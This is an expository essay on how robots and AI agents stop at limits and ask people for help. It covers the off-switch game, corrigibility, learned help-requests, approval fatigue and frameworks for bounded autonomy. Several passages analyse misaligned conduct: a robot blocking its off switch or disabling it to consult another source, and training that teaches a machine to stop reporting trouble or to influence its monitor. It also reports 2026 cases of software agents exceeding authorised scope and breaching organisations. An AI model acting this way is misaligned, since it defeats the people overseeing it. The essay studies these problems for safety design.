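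At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers, KQED reports. SFCTA mentions extra training for the people who answer the emergency line and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Since July 2026, California law has also required companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

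Marking the region seems the most valuable of these changes because one person's decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical questions, much as Manheim proposed. But it also removes a check on a night when other drivers and pedestrians are least predictable. Whether removing it is wise depends on how often the confirmations caught real mistakes. The senator's office asked Waymo what share of its sessions changed a car's plan, and the company's letter did not include a figure.

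### Learning when help is worth asking for

A robot can also make fewer requests by asking only when an answer is likely to help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to do this for a robot exploring tunnels and rough ground. A remote supervisor can place a waypoint on the robot's map, and the robot drives there before it resumes exploring on its own.

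The program learned when to ask for help through *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses recorded experience to learn which actions lead to the most reward, without the program trying any itself. The records came from 134 simulated missions with human interventions. At each step, the program uses recent data, including the robot's speed, the area it has explored, nearby obstacles and the time since its last request, to estimate the long-term value of asking and of carrying on. It then chooses the option with the higher value.

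The same network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how useful help will be. It learns the second prediction from how much new ground the robot covered after past interventions. Learning to make these predictions forces the network to pick up information that matters to the decision, though the predictions do not directly determine it.

The robot gains 1 point for every step on which it explores new ground and loses 1 for every other step. When it asks for help and a person intervenes, it gains a further 1 + 10/(1 + *e*⁻ᴬ) points if the explored area grows by *A*, which is between 6 and 11 points, and loses 1 if the intervention brings no progress. When it asks and nobody responds, it loses 1 if it gets moving again by itself, because the request was needless, and gains 1 if it stays stuck.

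This scoring gives little weight to human time. A successful request raises the score by at least six times as much as a failed one lowers it. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of helping is more than about one in seven, assuming that somebody responds and ignoring the effects on later steps. An operator looking after many robots would want a larger penalty.

Jiang and colleagues compared the program with three other rules. Under the *threshold* rule, the robot asks for help when it has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Under the *score-based* rule, which uses the two predictions directly, it asks when its expected progress without help is below 0.2 and the expected usefulness of help is above 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *LinUCB* is a standard method that estimates the immediate reward of asking and adds a bonus for uncertain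 options, but does not account for later effects.

The team ran the simulation 50 times with simulated experts and 50 times with simulated novices, which they modelled on 27 real people. Recovery time is how long the robot took to resume work after a request.

| Rule for asking | Experts: area explored | Experts: recovery | Novices: area explored | Novices: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 m² | 71 s | 190 m² | 101 s |
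| Score-based | 219 m² | 44 s | 205 m² | 64 s |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 39 s | 206 m² | 57 s |
| Learned program | 232 m² | 29 s | 217 m² | 41 s |

The learned program did best with both groups. When it chose when to ask for help, novices explored about as much as experts did under the score-based rule. Most of the gain over the threshold rule came from considering the likely value of help at all. LinUCB already does that, and the learned program explored only 3% more than LinUCB with experts and 5% more with novices. The learned program and the threshold rule differed more in how often they asked for help. Dividing the area explored by the area per request suggests that the threshold rule called novices about 40 times per run, compared with 13 for the learned program.

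The team also tested whether the interventions helped by replaying 40 situations with and without them. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with human help.

Real people are slower than the simulated ones, who answered every request at once. In the physical study, 20 participants, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while checking its labels of objects it had found. The robot explored an average of 569 m² in the session where it never asked for help, 596 m² when it used the threshold rule, and 678 m² when it used the learned program. With the learned program it made 10.7 requests per session, compared with 17.0 under the threshold rule, and 63% of its requests led to an intervention and new progress, compared with 47%. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned program. Recovery was also three seconds faster with it, though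 this could have been chance, and people trusted the robot about equally under all three conditions.

This is good evidence that a robot can achieve more while asking for help less often. It doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort, because the physical study did not include the score-based rule or LinUCB. The study also has no separate result for experts, so only the simulation supports the claim that they benefit.

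The most striking number for premise 5 is the 10.7. Even the better rule made more than one request a minute. If each request took 30 seconds of a person's attention, one robot would occupy its supervisor for more than half of every hour, and two would need more time than one person has. The terrain was deliberately hard, and a robot in a hospital corridor should need far less help. But the economics of keeping a person on call depend on what happens when several robots compete for that person's attention, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

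### What people do when machines ask too often

People who receive too many requests may keep answering them without reading them. The best recent figures come from software. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs computer code for its user. In manual mode, it asks permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

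That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic wants its customers to use an automated check instead of human approval, and that check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it let through, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

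Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Neither point easily explains the drop within sessions, though the testers who saw 50 requests may have differed from those who met the dangerous one early. Customers' behavior in their own work supports the same conclusion. About 62% of customers have at some time switched the requests off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed.

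These users approve one step after another rather than being on call for occasional requests. The evidence therefore counts more directly against approving every step than against having a machine ask rarely. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, thirteen times the rate for single commands. People may have more opinions about plans, but the difference suggests that they still read requests that look important, which favours asking rarely.

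Too many requests can therefore make premise 4 false as well as premise 5. Suppose a cautious trigger flags all of 100 dangerous commands, but also flags so many harmless ones that users stop only five of the dangerous ones. A narrower trigger flags only 60 of the dangerous commands but leaves users as alert as they were early in the session, so they stop about ten. Although it misses 40 dangerous commands, the narrower trigger prevents about twice as much harm. Fatigue also gives users, who are already prone to automation bias, another reason to accept what the machine proposes.

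### How costs set the threshold

Since moving a trigger's threshold trades missed failures against needless requests, the right setting depends on what each mistake costs.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates a chance *f* that it will fail if it carries on alone. A failure costs *L*, a request costs *c* in the porter's time and the robot's delay, and the porter prevents a share *s* of the failures he or she hears about. Asking saves *fsL* on average, so the robot should ask when that exceeds *c*:

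*f* > *c*/(*sL*)

If a request costs $2, a failed delivery costs $100, and the porter prevents 80% of failures, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 2.5%. If the failure is a late delivery of clean towels and costs $10, the threshold rises to 25%, so the robot's threshold should depend on what it is carrying.

Under the formula, the threshold should also rise as the queue grows, because each request delays the other waiting robots and so costs more. If the cost of a request rises from $2 to $10, the threshold for the $100 delivery rises from 2.5% to 12.5%. Waymo's cars did not make this adjustment in December, and kept asking for confirmations after delays had made them very expensive. But if a failure could kill a patient, *L* is so large that the threshold is almost zero, and the robot should wait its turn however long the queue is.

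Few detectors can estimate the chance of failure to within a few percentage points, so engineers can instead compare several settings on past data. In this invented example, the robot fails at 100 of 1,000 tasks when left alone. Each request costs $2, and we assume for now that the porter prevents every failure the robot flags.

| Setting | Failures flagged | Needless requests | Total cost at $10 per failure | Total cost at $100 per failure |
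|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks rarely | 40 | 45 | $770 | $6,170 |
| Asks sometimes | 60 | 135 | $790 | $4,390 |
| Asks often | 80 | 360 | $1,080 | $2,880 |

The robot should ask more often when failures cost more. But the last row assumes that a porter who gets 440 calls is as careful as one who gets 85. If the extra calls tire the porter so much that he or she prevents only half of the flagged failures, the bottom right-hand figure becomes $6,880, which makes asking often the worst setting instead of the best. An engineer who ignores fatigue will therefore set the trigger too low, especially when failures are expensive.

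KnowNo's engineers choose a tolerated error rate and accept however many requests for help follow, and the system asked for help in most of its trials. A hospital with one porter may have to start with the number of requests the porter can answer carefully, perhaps ten an hour, and then measure how many failures go undetected at the threshold that produces ten. If that is more than the hospital can accept, it needs a better detector or a second porter, because no threshold will keep both requests and failures within its limits.

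## Whether a machine has reason to ask and to respect its limits

Premise 6 is that the machine neither works around its boundary nor stops asking for help. A delivery robot can learn to creep past beds without setting off its trigger even if it has no wish to escape supervision. It only has to try many ways of moving while the training program reinforces those that score well. Whether this defeats the limit depends on what enforces it.

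### Limits that need no cooperation

Designers can enforce a boundary from outside. The safety filter on the F-16 corrected the pilot's commands whether or not he agreed, and a governor on the delivery robot's motors would cap its speed even if its planner were badly trained, faulty or under an attacker's control. A self-applied boundary works only if the machine's own software detects the limit and sends a request for help. KnowNo has a boundary of this kind, as does any robot whose network has learned when to call for help.

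Enforcement protects only the limit the designer wrote. The creeping robot obeys its speed cap and never sets off its trigger. A separate monitor could measure the robot's progress over the last minute and call the porter itself, so the request would no longer depend on the planner. The monitor should have its own sensors and processor, and the planner should be unable to change the monitor's settings. Otherwise the planner may learn to influence the measurement without changing how the robot moves.

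No such monitor can cover hazards that depend on meaning, such as a guest's peanut allergy. For those, designers have to rely on the machine's own software to ask a human, so it matters whether asking scores well by the standard the software applies.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this question as a small mathematical game between a robot and a person. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. The person knows how much it is worth but cannot write down everything they know as instructions.

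Suppose the action is a shortcut through a ward. With probability 0.9 it saves time, which is worth +10, and with probability 0.1 it wakes a patient who badly needs sleep, which is worth −20. Taking the shortcut without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A porter who never erred would allow the good shortcuts and stop the bad ones, so asking would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average.

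Real porters make mistakes. If the porter is wrong with probability *e*, the robot benefits from a good shortcut with probability 1 − *e* and otherwise takes a bad one. Asking is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*, which beats the 7 it gets alone only while *e* is below 2/11, about 0.18. With a porter who is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth 7.9, but at 30% it is worth 5.7 and the robot does better alone. If the robot also loses 1 point per request for the delay and the porter's time, asking helps only while *e* is below 1/11, about 9%. If it loses 2 points, it gains nothing by asking even a perfect porter.

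Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the better of acting and switching off, whatever the robot believes about the action. The advantage of asking equals the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good or the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. Here these are 9 and 2, so asking gains 2 points. Asking gains something whenever the robot gives both cases some chance, because the person's answer carries information about what the action is worth, and free information cannot make a sensible decision worse on average.

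The proof works only if getting the information doesn't reduce the payoff, as the 2-point request illustrates. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on this condition.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and to people who err at different rates on good and bad actions. Asking is better than acting when the harm the person prevents outweighs the good they block by mistake. A nervous porter who stops every bad shortcut but also refuses a fifth of the good ones prevents 2 points of harm and blocks 1.8 points of good, so asking is only slightly better than acting. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. An inattentive porter who stopped bad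 shortcuts at the same rate would prevent about 0.27 points of harm per shortcut, and refusing only 3% of the good ones would cancel that benefit.

Premise 6 depends partly on premise 4, because even a machine built purely to benefit people has reason to ask them for help only if they answer well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. That may describe a porter choosing between corridors, but it is a poor description of people in emergencies, such as the crew of Air France 447, who made their mistakes when the lives of everyone on board were at stake.

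### Machines that are too sure

A machine that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring, which is the main objection to relying on this result. If the robot's software gives the shortcut a 100% chance of being worth +10, acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 10(1 − *e*), which is at most 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this too, and not deferring is sometimes right. In their example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

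A small error in a robot's confidence can stop it from asking a good porter for help. Suppose the robot puts the chance of waking a patient at 1% when it is really 10%. By its own calculation, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will not ask anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. At the true 10% risk, asking a porter who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.45, while acting alone is worth 7.

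Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines as uncertain about what people want as the evidence warrants. A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. In their simulations, added uncertainty reduced a robot's usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for general-purpose robots, whose uncertainty is also the hardest to calibrate.

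*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the result but stresses its conditions. The machine must have well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and treat the person's decisions as reasonably sound evidence. It must also have no other way to get the same information, a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise. A machine with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. It is fine for a delivery robot to look up a ward's rest hours instead of calling the porter, but dangerous for it to disable its switch first. A switch that the robot's software cannot reach prevents this.

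The machine may also know things that the person does not. Garber and colleagues imagine an assistant that has a piece of code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version is on the computer. All four combinations are equally likely:

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
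|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without describing the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. So always asking is not the best policy here, even with a perfectly rational user.

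If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, which would give an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to pass on everything it has observed can leave the whole decision to a rational person. This is another reason to send the porter more than a single picture. But they also prove that the best policy can involve asking less with a limited channel than with none, so adding a little information to a help request may not make a machine defer more.

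These games describe an ideal machine that calculates what is best for a person. Most delivery robots don't calculate this, and ask for help because a programmer wrote a trigger. The results matter more for a robot that learns when to ask, since training tends to remove any behaviour that lowers the robot's score.

### Learning with a mentor

The off-switch game covers a single decision. A machine that works for years also has to learn, and most learning algorithms work by trying everything and seeing what goes well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. A learner that tries the wrong one cannot go back. Much of the theory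 avoids this problem by assuming the learner can recover from any error or restarts after each attempt.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, lets the learner ask a mentor for help. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crash. Plaut and colleagues measure success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every decision and comparing the result with what the mentor would have achieved. The usual measure requires only that the *average* error per decision shrink towards zero. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreparable harm at each decision has a low average error, but only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without such harm.

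The theory makes several assumptions:

- The mentor always answers, by showing what he or she would do, and follows a fixed policy. The mentor may be imperfect, in which case the machine learns to be nearly as safe as the mentor and no safer.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.
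- The machine can measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules that a machine could learn from examples if no mistake were catastrophic.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the last assumption, or something like it, is necessary. Without it, any machine whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe.

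To see why, suppose that situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 short sections, and that a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. A machine that makes a million decisions but asks for help only 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so about 450,000 of its decisions are wrong. Because similar situations carry similar risks, each wrong decision adds an average risk of catastrophe of only about 1 in 40,000. But the machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is below 1 in 70,000.

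When the mentor's policy is learnable, a fairly simple algorithm succeeds. It gives more weight to candidate rules that have matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of them. It asks at random now and then to keep testing the rules. It also asks before taking an action if the new situation is too far from every stored one in which the mentor chose that action. The random questions keep wrong decisions rare, and the distance test limits the harm each wrong decision can do.

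When a single measurement describes each situation, the theorem shows that the number of wrong decisions grows no faster than *T*^(1/3), where *T* is the total number of decisions, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. The risk that each wrong decision adds shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−2/3), so the total extra risk shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/3). The number of requests for help grows no faster than *T*^(5/6), so requests grow more slowly than decisions.

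If one machine is planned to make 1,000 times as many decisions as another, the bounds allow it ten times as many mistakes, each with a hundredth of the risk, so its total extra risk is a tenth as large. It makes about 316 times as many requests for help, so the share of its decisions that need one is about a third as large. The machine with the longer planned lifetime has a stricter distance test from the start, so the result does not mean that a given robot becomes safer as it ages.

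The 2025 paper extends the theory to actions with lasting effects and to machines that must do useful work as well as avoid disaster. It compares the machine with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently, so a machine that ends up in "Hell" is still judged against how the mentor would have done, even if it then makes the best available choices. The machine's average shortfall per decision and its rate of requests for help both tend to zero. A related paper with Plaut as joint first author, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), considers learners that may abstain.

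This result is encouraging in theory because it shows that a machine can ask less and less without accepting more danger. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it is a long way from a working robot. With ten measurements per situation instead of one, the 2024 bounds allow the share of decisions that need a request to fall by only about 15% when the number of decisions grows a thousandfold, and a camera image contains thousands of measurements. The method also requires a perfect measure of distance, which the 2025 paper likens to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, so it would fail if a waxed floor looked exactly like a dry one.

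The theorems also concern a machine whose algorithm includes a rule for asking. They do not show that a machine trained on rewards would adopt such a rule. Plaut and colleagues treat performance and the number of requests as separate goals, and say it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. Engineers who train a robot with a single reward have to decide how to weigh the two.

### How training can teach a machine not to ask

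Suppose engineers give the delivery robot 10 points for each delivery and deduct 1 point for each request. Asking then raises its expected score when it increases the chance of a delivery by more than 10 percentage points, which is sensible for a blocked corridor. But if the robot is about to squeeze past a drip stand, it will probably deliver the medicine whether or not it pulls out the patient's tube, and it loses no points for pulling the tube out. It would lose 1 point by asking and gain nothing, so training would teach it not to ask.

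The size of the penalty for asking also matters. Doubling it made Igbinedion and Karaman's robot ask for help less often and fail more often, whereas Jiang and colleagues give the helper's time little weight in their reward.

Removing the penalty for requests would leave the porter with endless calls. A better approach is to match the penalty to the actual burden of a request and have the reward account for the harm that a request could prevent. Accounting for that harm is difficult. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that robots depend on sensors, people or learned detectors to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and that an automatic check can miss what it does not sense. Training can then reinforce the mistake. The harms missing from the reward will therefore often be those that the robot's sensors miss, which is where a person's view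 would help most.

A second problem arises when a person rescues the robot during training. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. If a robot arm jams a cup against the rim of its holder, and a person frees the cup and finishes the job, the critic may attribute the success to the jamming movement. The arm then learns to repeat a movement that works only when someone is there to correct it, and it has no reason to ask for help first.

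*TORL-VLA* (2026) proposes a remedy and tests it on an arm that places a coffee cup in a tight holder, locks a latch and handles an egg. The system records whether the robot or a person controlled each movement, and it adds a second critic. Where control passes from the robot to the person, this critic ignores all later reward and subtracts a penalty. If success earns 1 point and the person has a 90% chance of finishing the job, an ordinary critic would value the jamming movement at 0.9, ignoring the usual discount for delay. With a penalty of 0.2, the second critic would value it at −0.2.

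Training then penalises a change to the robot's movements if the second critic rates the changed movements below the original ones. The person's corrections stay in the data, so the robot still learns to imitate them.

In tests without human help, the full system succeeded in all 30 trials with the cup, all 30 with the egg and 29 of 30 with the latch. Without the second critic, it succeeded in 26 to 28 trials on each task and learned the latch task more slowly. The method addresses a real flaw, but a difference of a few trials in 30 could partly be chance, and the paper covers only one set-up.

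The robot in *TORL-VLA* never asks for help, because the person decides when to take over. The robot is penalized for its behaviour just before each takeover. Engineers should be careful about copying this penalty for a robot that does ask, because each takeover would follow a request, and the request would be penalized too. The robot could avoid the penalty by carrying on without asking. It would be better to treat the request as a separate action and credit it with the rescue, so that only the movement that caused the trouble loses value.

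When a robot decides whether to ask for help, a fall in requests could therefore mean that it has mastered the task or that it has stopped reporting trouble. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), another system for training robots with human help, the person steps in often at first and not at all by the end. Because the person watches the robot and decides when to step in, this decline is good evidence that the robot has improved.

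A hospital could find out by reviewing a random sample of the deliveries that the robot completed without asking for help. If reviewers found trouble in 1 of 100 such deliveries before further training and 8 of 100 afterwards, the drop in calls would be a warning. The sample has to be random and outside the robot's control, much like the mentor algorithm's random questions, because a robot that has learned not to ask will not flag the deliveries where it should have asked.

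### Software agents that exceeded their scope

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on computers, had acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, described another case. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

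In these cases, developers had defined what the agents were supposed to do, and the agents did other things. This is strong evidence that stating a limit is different from enforcing it. The cases also show that an outside boundary protects only as well as its builders set it up, since Anthropic's breaches happened in tests that people had misconfigured.

The breaches are much weaker evidence about robots. They happened during tests of computer security, which are a poor guide to how a machine behaves when it carries medicines. They do not show how often breaches happen in ordinary use, or that the agents had a general drive to escape control. A delivery robot with a fixed planner, a stored map and a governor on its motors has few ways to exceed its scope, and nobody has to trust the robot's judgement for the governor to work.

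The comparison is closer if a general-purpose agent runs the robot and can write code or reach other computers. The robot could then act outside its scope through software as well as by driving. Luo and colleagues point out that engineers can often restore software from a saved copy but cannot repair a damaged object that way. The same failure rate could therefore cause more lasting harm in a robot, which is a good reason to keep its speed limit and off switch outside the agent's control.

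## How the design compares with other forms of human oversight

Someone has to press an off switch, even one that the robot's software cannot interfere with. There are several other ways to involve a person, and the methods differ mainly in who has to notice the mistake.

Suppose the delivery robot misreads a label and plans to take a heart drug to the wrong ward. If a porter must approve every action, the wrong destination appears on the porter's screen before the robot moves, among hundreds of correct ones. Someone watching the robot continuously may see it turn the wrong way and take control. If the robot has only an emergency stop, it keeps going until someone nearby realises the delivery is wrong and presses the button. A *corrigible* robot, one built not to resist correction, accepts a new destination once somebody has found the mistake. A robot that stops at its limits asks for help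 if its confidence in the label is low enough to trigger a stop, but delivers the drug to the wrong ward if its confidence is high.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who acts | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The person approving | The machine, once the person agrees | At the speed of human review, every time | Mistakes that look right on the screen or get past a tired reviewer |
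| Continuous monitoring | The watcher | The watcher | Within seconds, if the watcher is alert | Failures that develop faster than people react, or during a lapse of attention |
| Emergency stop | Anyone near the switch, or an automatic monitor | Whoever or whatever triggers the stop | Almost at once after that | Problems nobody sees, and the danger of stopping in a bad place |
| Corrigibility | Any person who happens to find the mistake | That person corrects the machine, which complies | Only as fast as someone finds the mistake | Every mistake that nobody finds |
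| Stopping at a limit and asking | The machine's trigger | The machine stops and a person decides | The stop is quick, and the answer takes seconds to minutes | Hazards inside the boundary and hazards the trigger does not detect |

Stopping and asking relies on the machine to detect the problem. This lets one person serve many machines, but the machine won't ask for help when it is confident and wrong. The other forms of oversight can catch some of those mistakes, so a designer may want to combine them with stopping and asking. For example, an emergency stop is cheap to add, and a nurse who sees a robot heading for a wet floor can use it even if the robot's software has not detected the hazard.

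The stop is still a weak safeguard on its own. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI systems that act on their surroundings, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. If a nurse needs three seconds to reach the button, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 4.5 m in that time. Zhu and Cai would let a machine do more only when there is evidence that its authority is limited, its failures are detected, and it can recover safely.

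Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) reaches a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that used AI agents. It describes people setting an agent's task, constraints and permissions beforehand, watching it work, and auditing its work afterwards. It found all three necessary but limited. An operating boundary is set in the first of these steps. A hospital that relied only on the boundary and its triggers would have no audit to show which mistakes had got through.

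### Machines that accept correction

Corrigibility is a property of a machine's goals or training, so a machine can have an excellent off switch and still not be corrigible. Nate Soares and colleagues defined the term in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down. It does not deceive them, and if a safety measure such as the off switch breaks, it fixes the fault or tells them.

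This is hard to build into a machine that maximises a score. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for a delivery and none if a porter switches it off on the way. If it can block the switch, it scores better by doing so. Designers could also give it 10 points for being switched off, which would remove its reason to resist. But if they gave it 12, the robot would do better by getting someone to switch it off. The points for being switched off have to match what the robot expects to score by carrying on, and that changes as it works. Even if they matched exactly, the robot would gain nothing by reporting a broken switch, so it would still not meet the definition.

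The off-switch game gives the machine a different reason to defer, its uncertainty about what people want. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* applies this idea to interactions with many steps. A person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine does best by learning from what the person says and does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that this requires a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and that such models can be wrong.

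Premise 6 requires a machine both to ask for help and to accept correction, because it can do either without the other. The corrigible robot with the heart drug does nothing wrong by the standard of corrigibility when it delivers the drug to the wrong ward, as long as it goes back when told, even if it never asked for help. A robot could also send the porter a question and then ignore the answer.

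### Control and oversight

Seven years after Manheim proposed dynamic safety envelopes, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argued in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that laws and standards use "control" and "oversight" as if they meant the same thing. In their terms, *control* is operational, and engineers or operators apply it before or during use to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place after the fact or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones.

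Oversight can also prevent a failure, but only by triggering some form of control. Their example is anomaly detection, in which people are not continuously involved but can intervene when they receive an alert. A person on call is in almost the same position. The robot's one-metre limit is control, the alert to the porter is oversight, and the porter's answer is control again. If the porter gets the alert but cannot reroute or stop the robot, the hospital has oversight but cannot prevent the failure.

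Limits that work without a person need a formal description of the machine and of every situation in which they must hold. Engineers can supply this for a fuel injector but not for a household robot. Oversight needs the ability to detect failures, and its other features don't matter without that ability. These two conditions are the same as premises 1 and 2, and Manheim and Homewood do not claim that designers can always meet them.

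They also show how a change of use can break a working arrangement. A self-driving car that pulls over and awaits instructions may rely on somebody inside to notice if something is wrong, but nobody is inside if the same car starts carrying parcels. The Cruise robotaxi was empty on the night of its collision, so no passenger could shout or press a button. Manheim and Homewood want operators to reassess supervision whenever the use of a system changes.

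### Setting limits in advance or approving each action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a framework for "bounded autonomy" that centers on the difference between approving actions and setting limits for them. Ghanem wrote it for AI systems that write, defend and test software, but its levels also fit a robot.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | May supply information | Perform the action |
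| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares an action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action, ideally after forming their own view |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts alone within limits set in advance, on actions that are reversible or have bounded consequences | Set the limits, veto or halt when necessary, and audit a sample |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts alone | Learn of it afterwards or not at all |

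Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are really about whether people mean L2 or L3, and that the answer should differ from action to action. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an opponent could manipulate the machine's inputs. Reversibility matters most, because a mistake that someone can undo causes only a limited loss.

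For the delivery robot, choosing the east corridor could be L3 or even L4, since the robot can turn round and little is at stake. Releasing a dangerous drug to whoever is at the ward door should be L2, because nobody can take back a dose that a patient has swallowed. People always decide whether to raise the robot's speed limit, since Ghanem never lets a machine change its own limits.

A machine that stops and asks operates at L3 within its limits and at L2 when it reaches them. In Ghanem's scheme, an action outside the limits waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine is not allowed to take it. But L3 also includes a supervisor who can veto actions as they happen and who audits some of them later. A person who is only on call does neither, so the basic version of the design provides less human oversight than L3.

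A simple count does not support Ghanem's argument that auditing a sample inside well-drawn limits catches more mistakes than approving every decision at high volume. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and 10 are wrong. An auditor who carefully checks 50 finds one wrong decision every two days on average, after it has happened. A bored porter who approves all 1,000 and stops only a tenth of the mistakes still prevents one a day.

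Auditing works better against a recurring fault. The 50 checks have a 39% chance of including at least one mistake on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. Engineers can then change the limit, which may prevent all ten mistakes a day from then on. At 30 seconds a check, the auditor spends 25 minutes a day, while the porter spends more than eight hours. The audit is therefore worthwhile if the hospital can tolerate a week of mistakes, which is why the framework reserves L3 mostly for reversible actions.

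#### Whether the person adds an independent check

A person's approval adds little if the person makes the same mistakes as the machine. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this, the *coincident-failure ratio*:

*ρ* = share of all decisions that are wrong and pass the check / (machine's error rate × checker's miss rate on unrelated errors)

Suppose the robot chooses wrongly 10% of the time, and the porter misses 20% of the errors that testers plant, which did not come from the robot. If the porter's mistakes were independent of the robot's, 2% of all decisions would be wrong and missed by the porter. If the real figure is 6%, *ρ* is 3, and the porter is missing 60% of the robot's errors.

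This could happen because some cases are hard for everyone, or because the porter sees the robot's suggestion first and adopts its assumptions. Replacing the porter with a second AI system doesn't necessarily help, since two systems trained on similar data may miss the same errors. A barcode scanner would fail for different reasons, but it could check only that the label matches the order. A person who knows the patient would still be needed to catch an error in the order itself.

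Ghanem presents the framework's main claims as hypotheses to test and has not measured whether the framework prevents accidents. The ratio is still useful, because a hospital could calculate it from a few hundred planted errors before deciding how much to rely on its porters.

### Extending proofs to general AI systems

The need for a person would shrink if designers could prove more of what a machine does. In 2018 Manheim thought that provable limits were possible only where the dynamics were fully known. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend them to far more general systems, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

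- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, by producing a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

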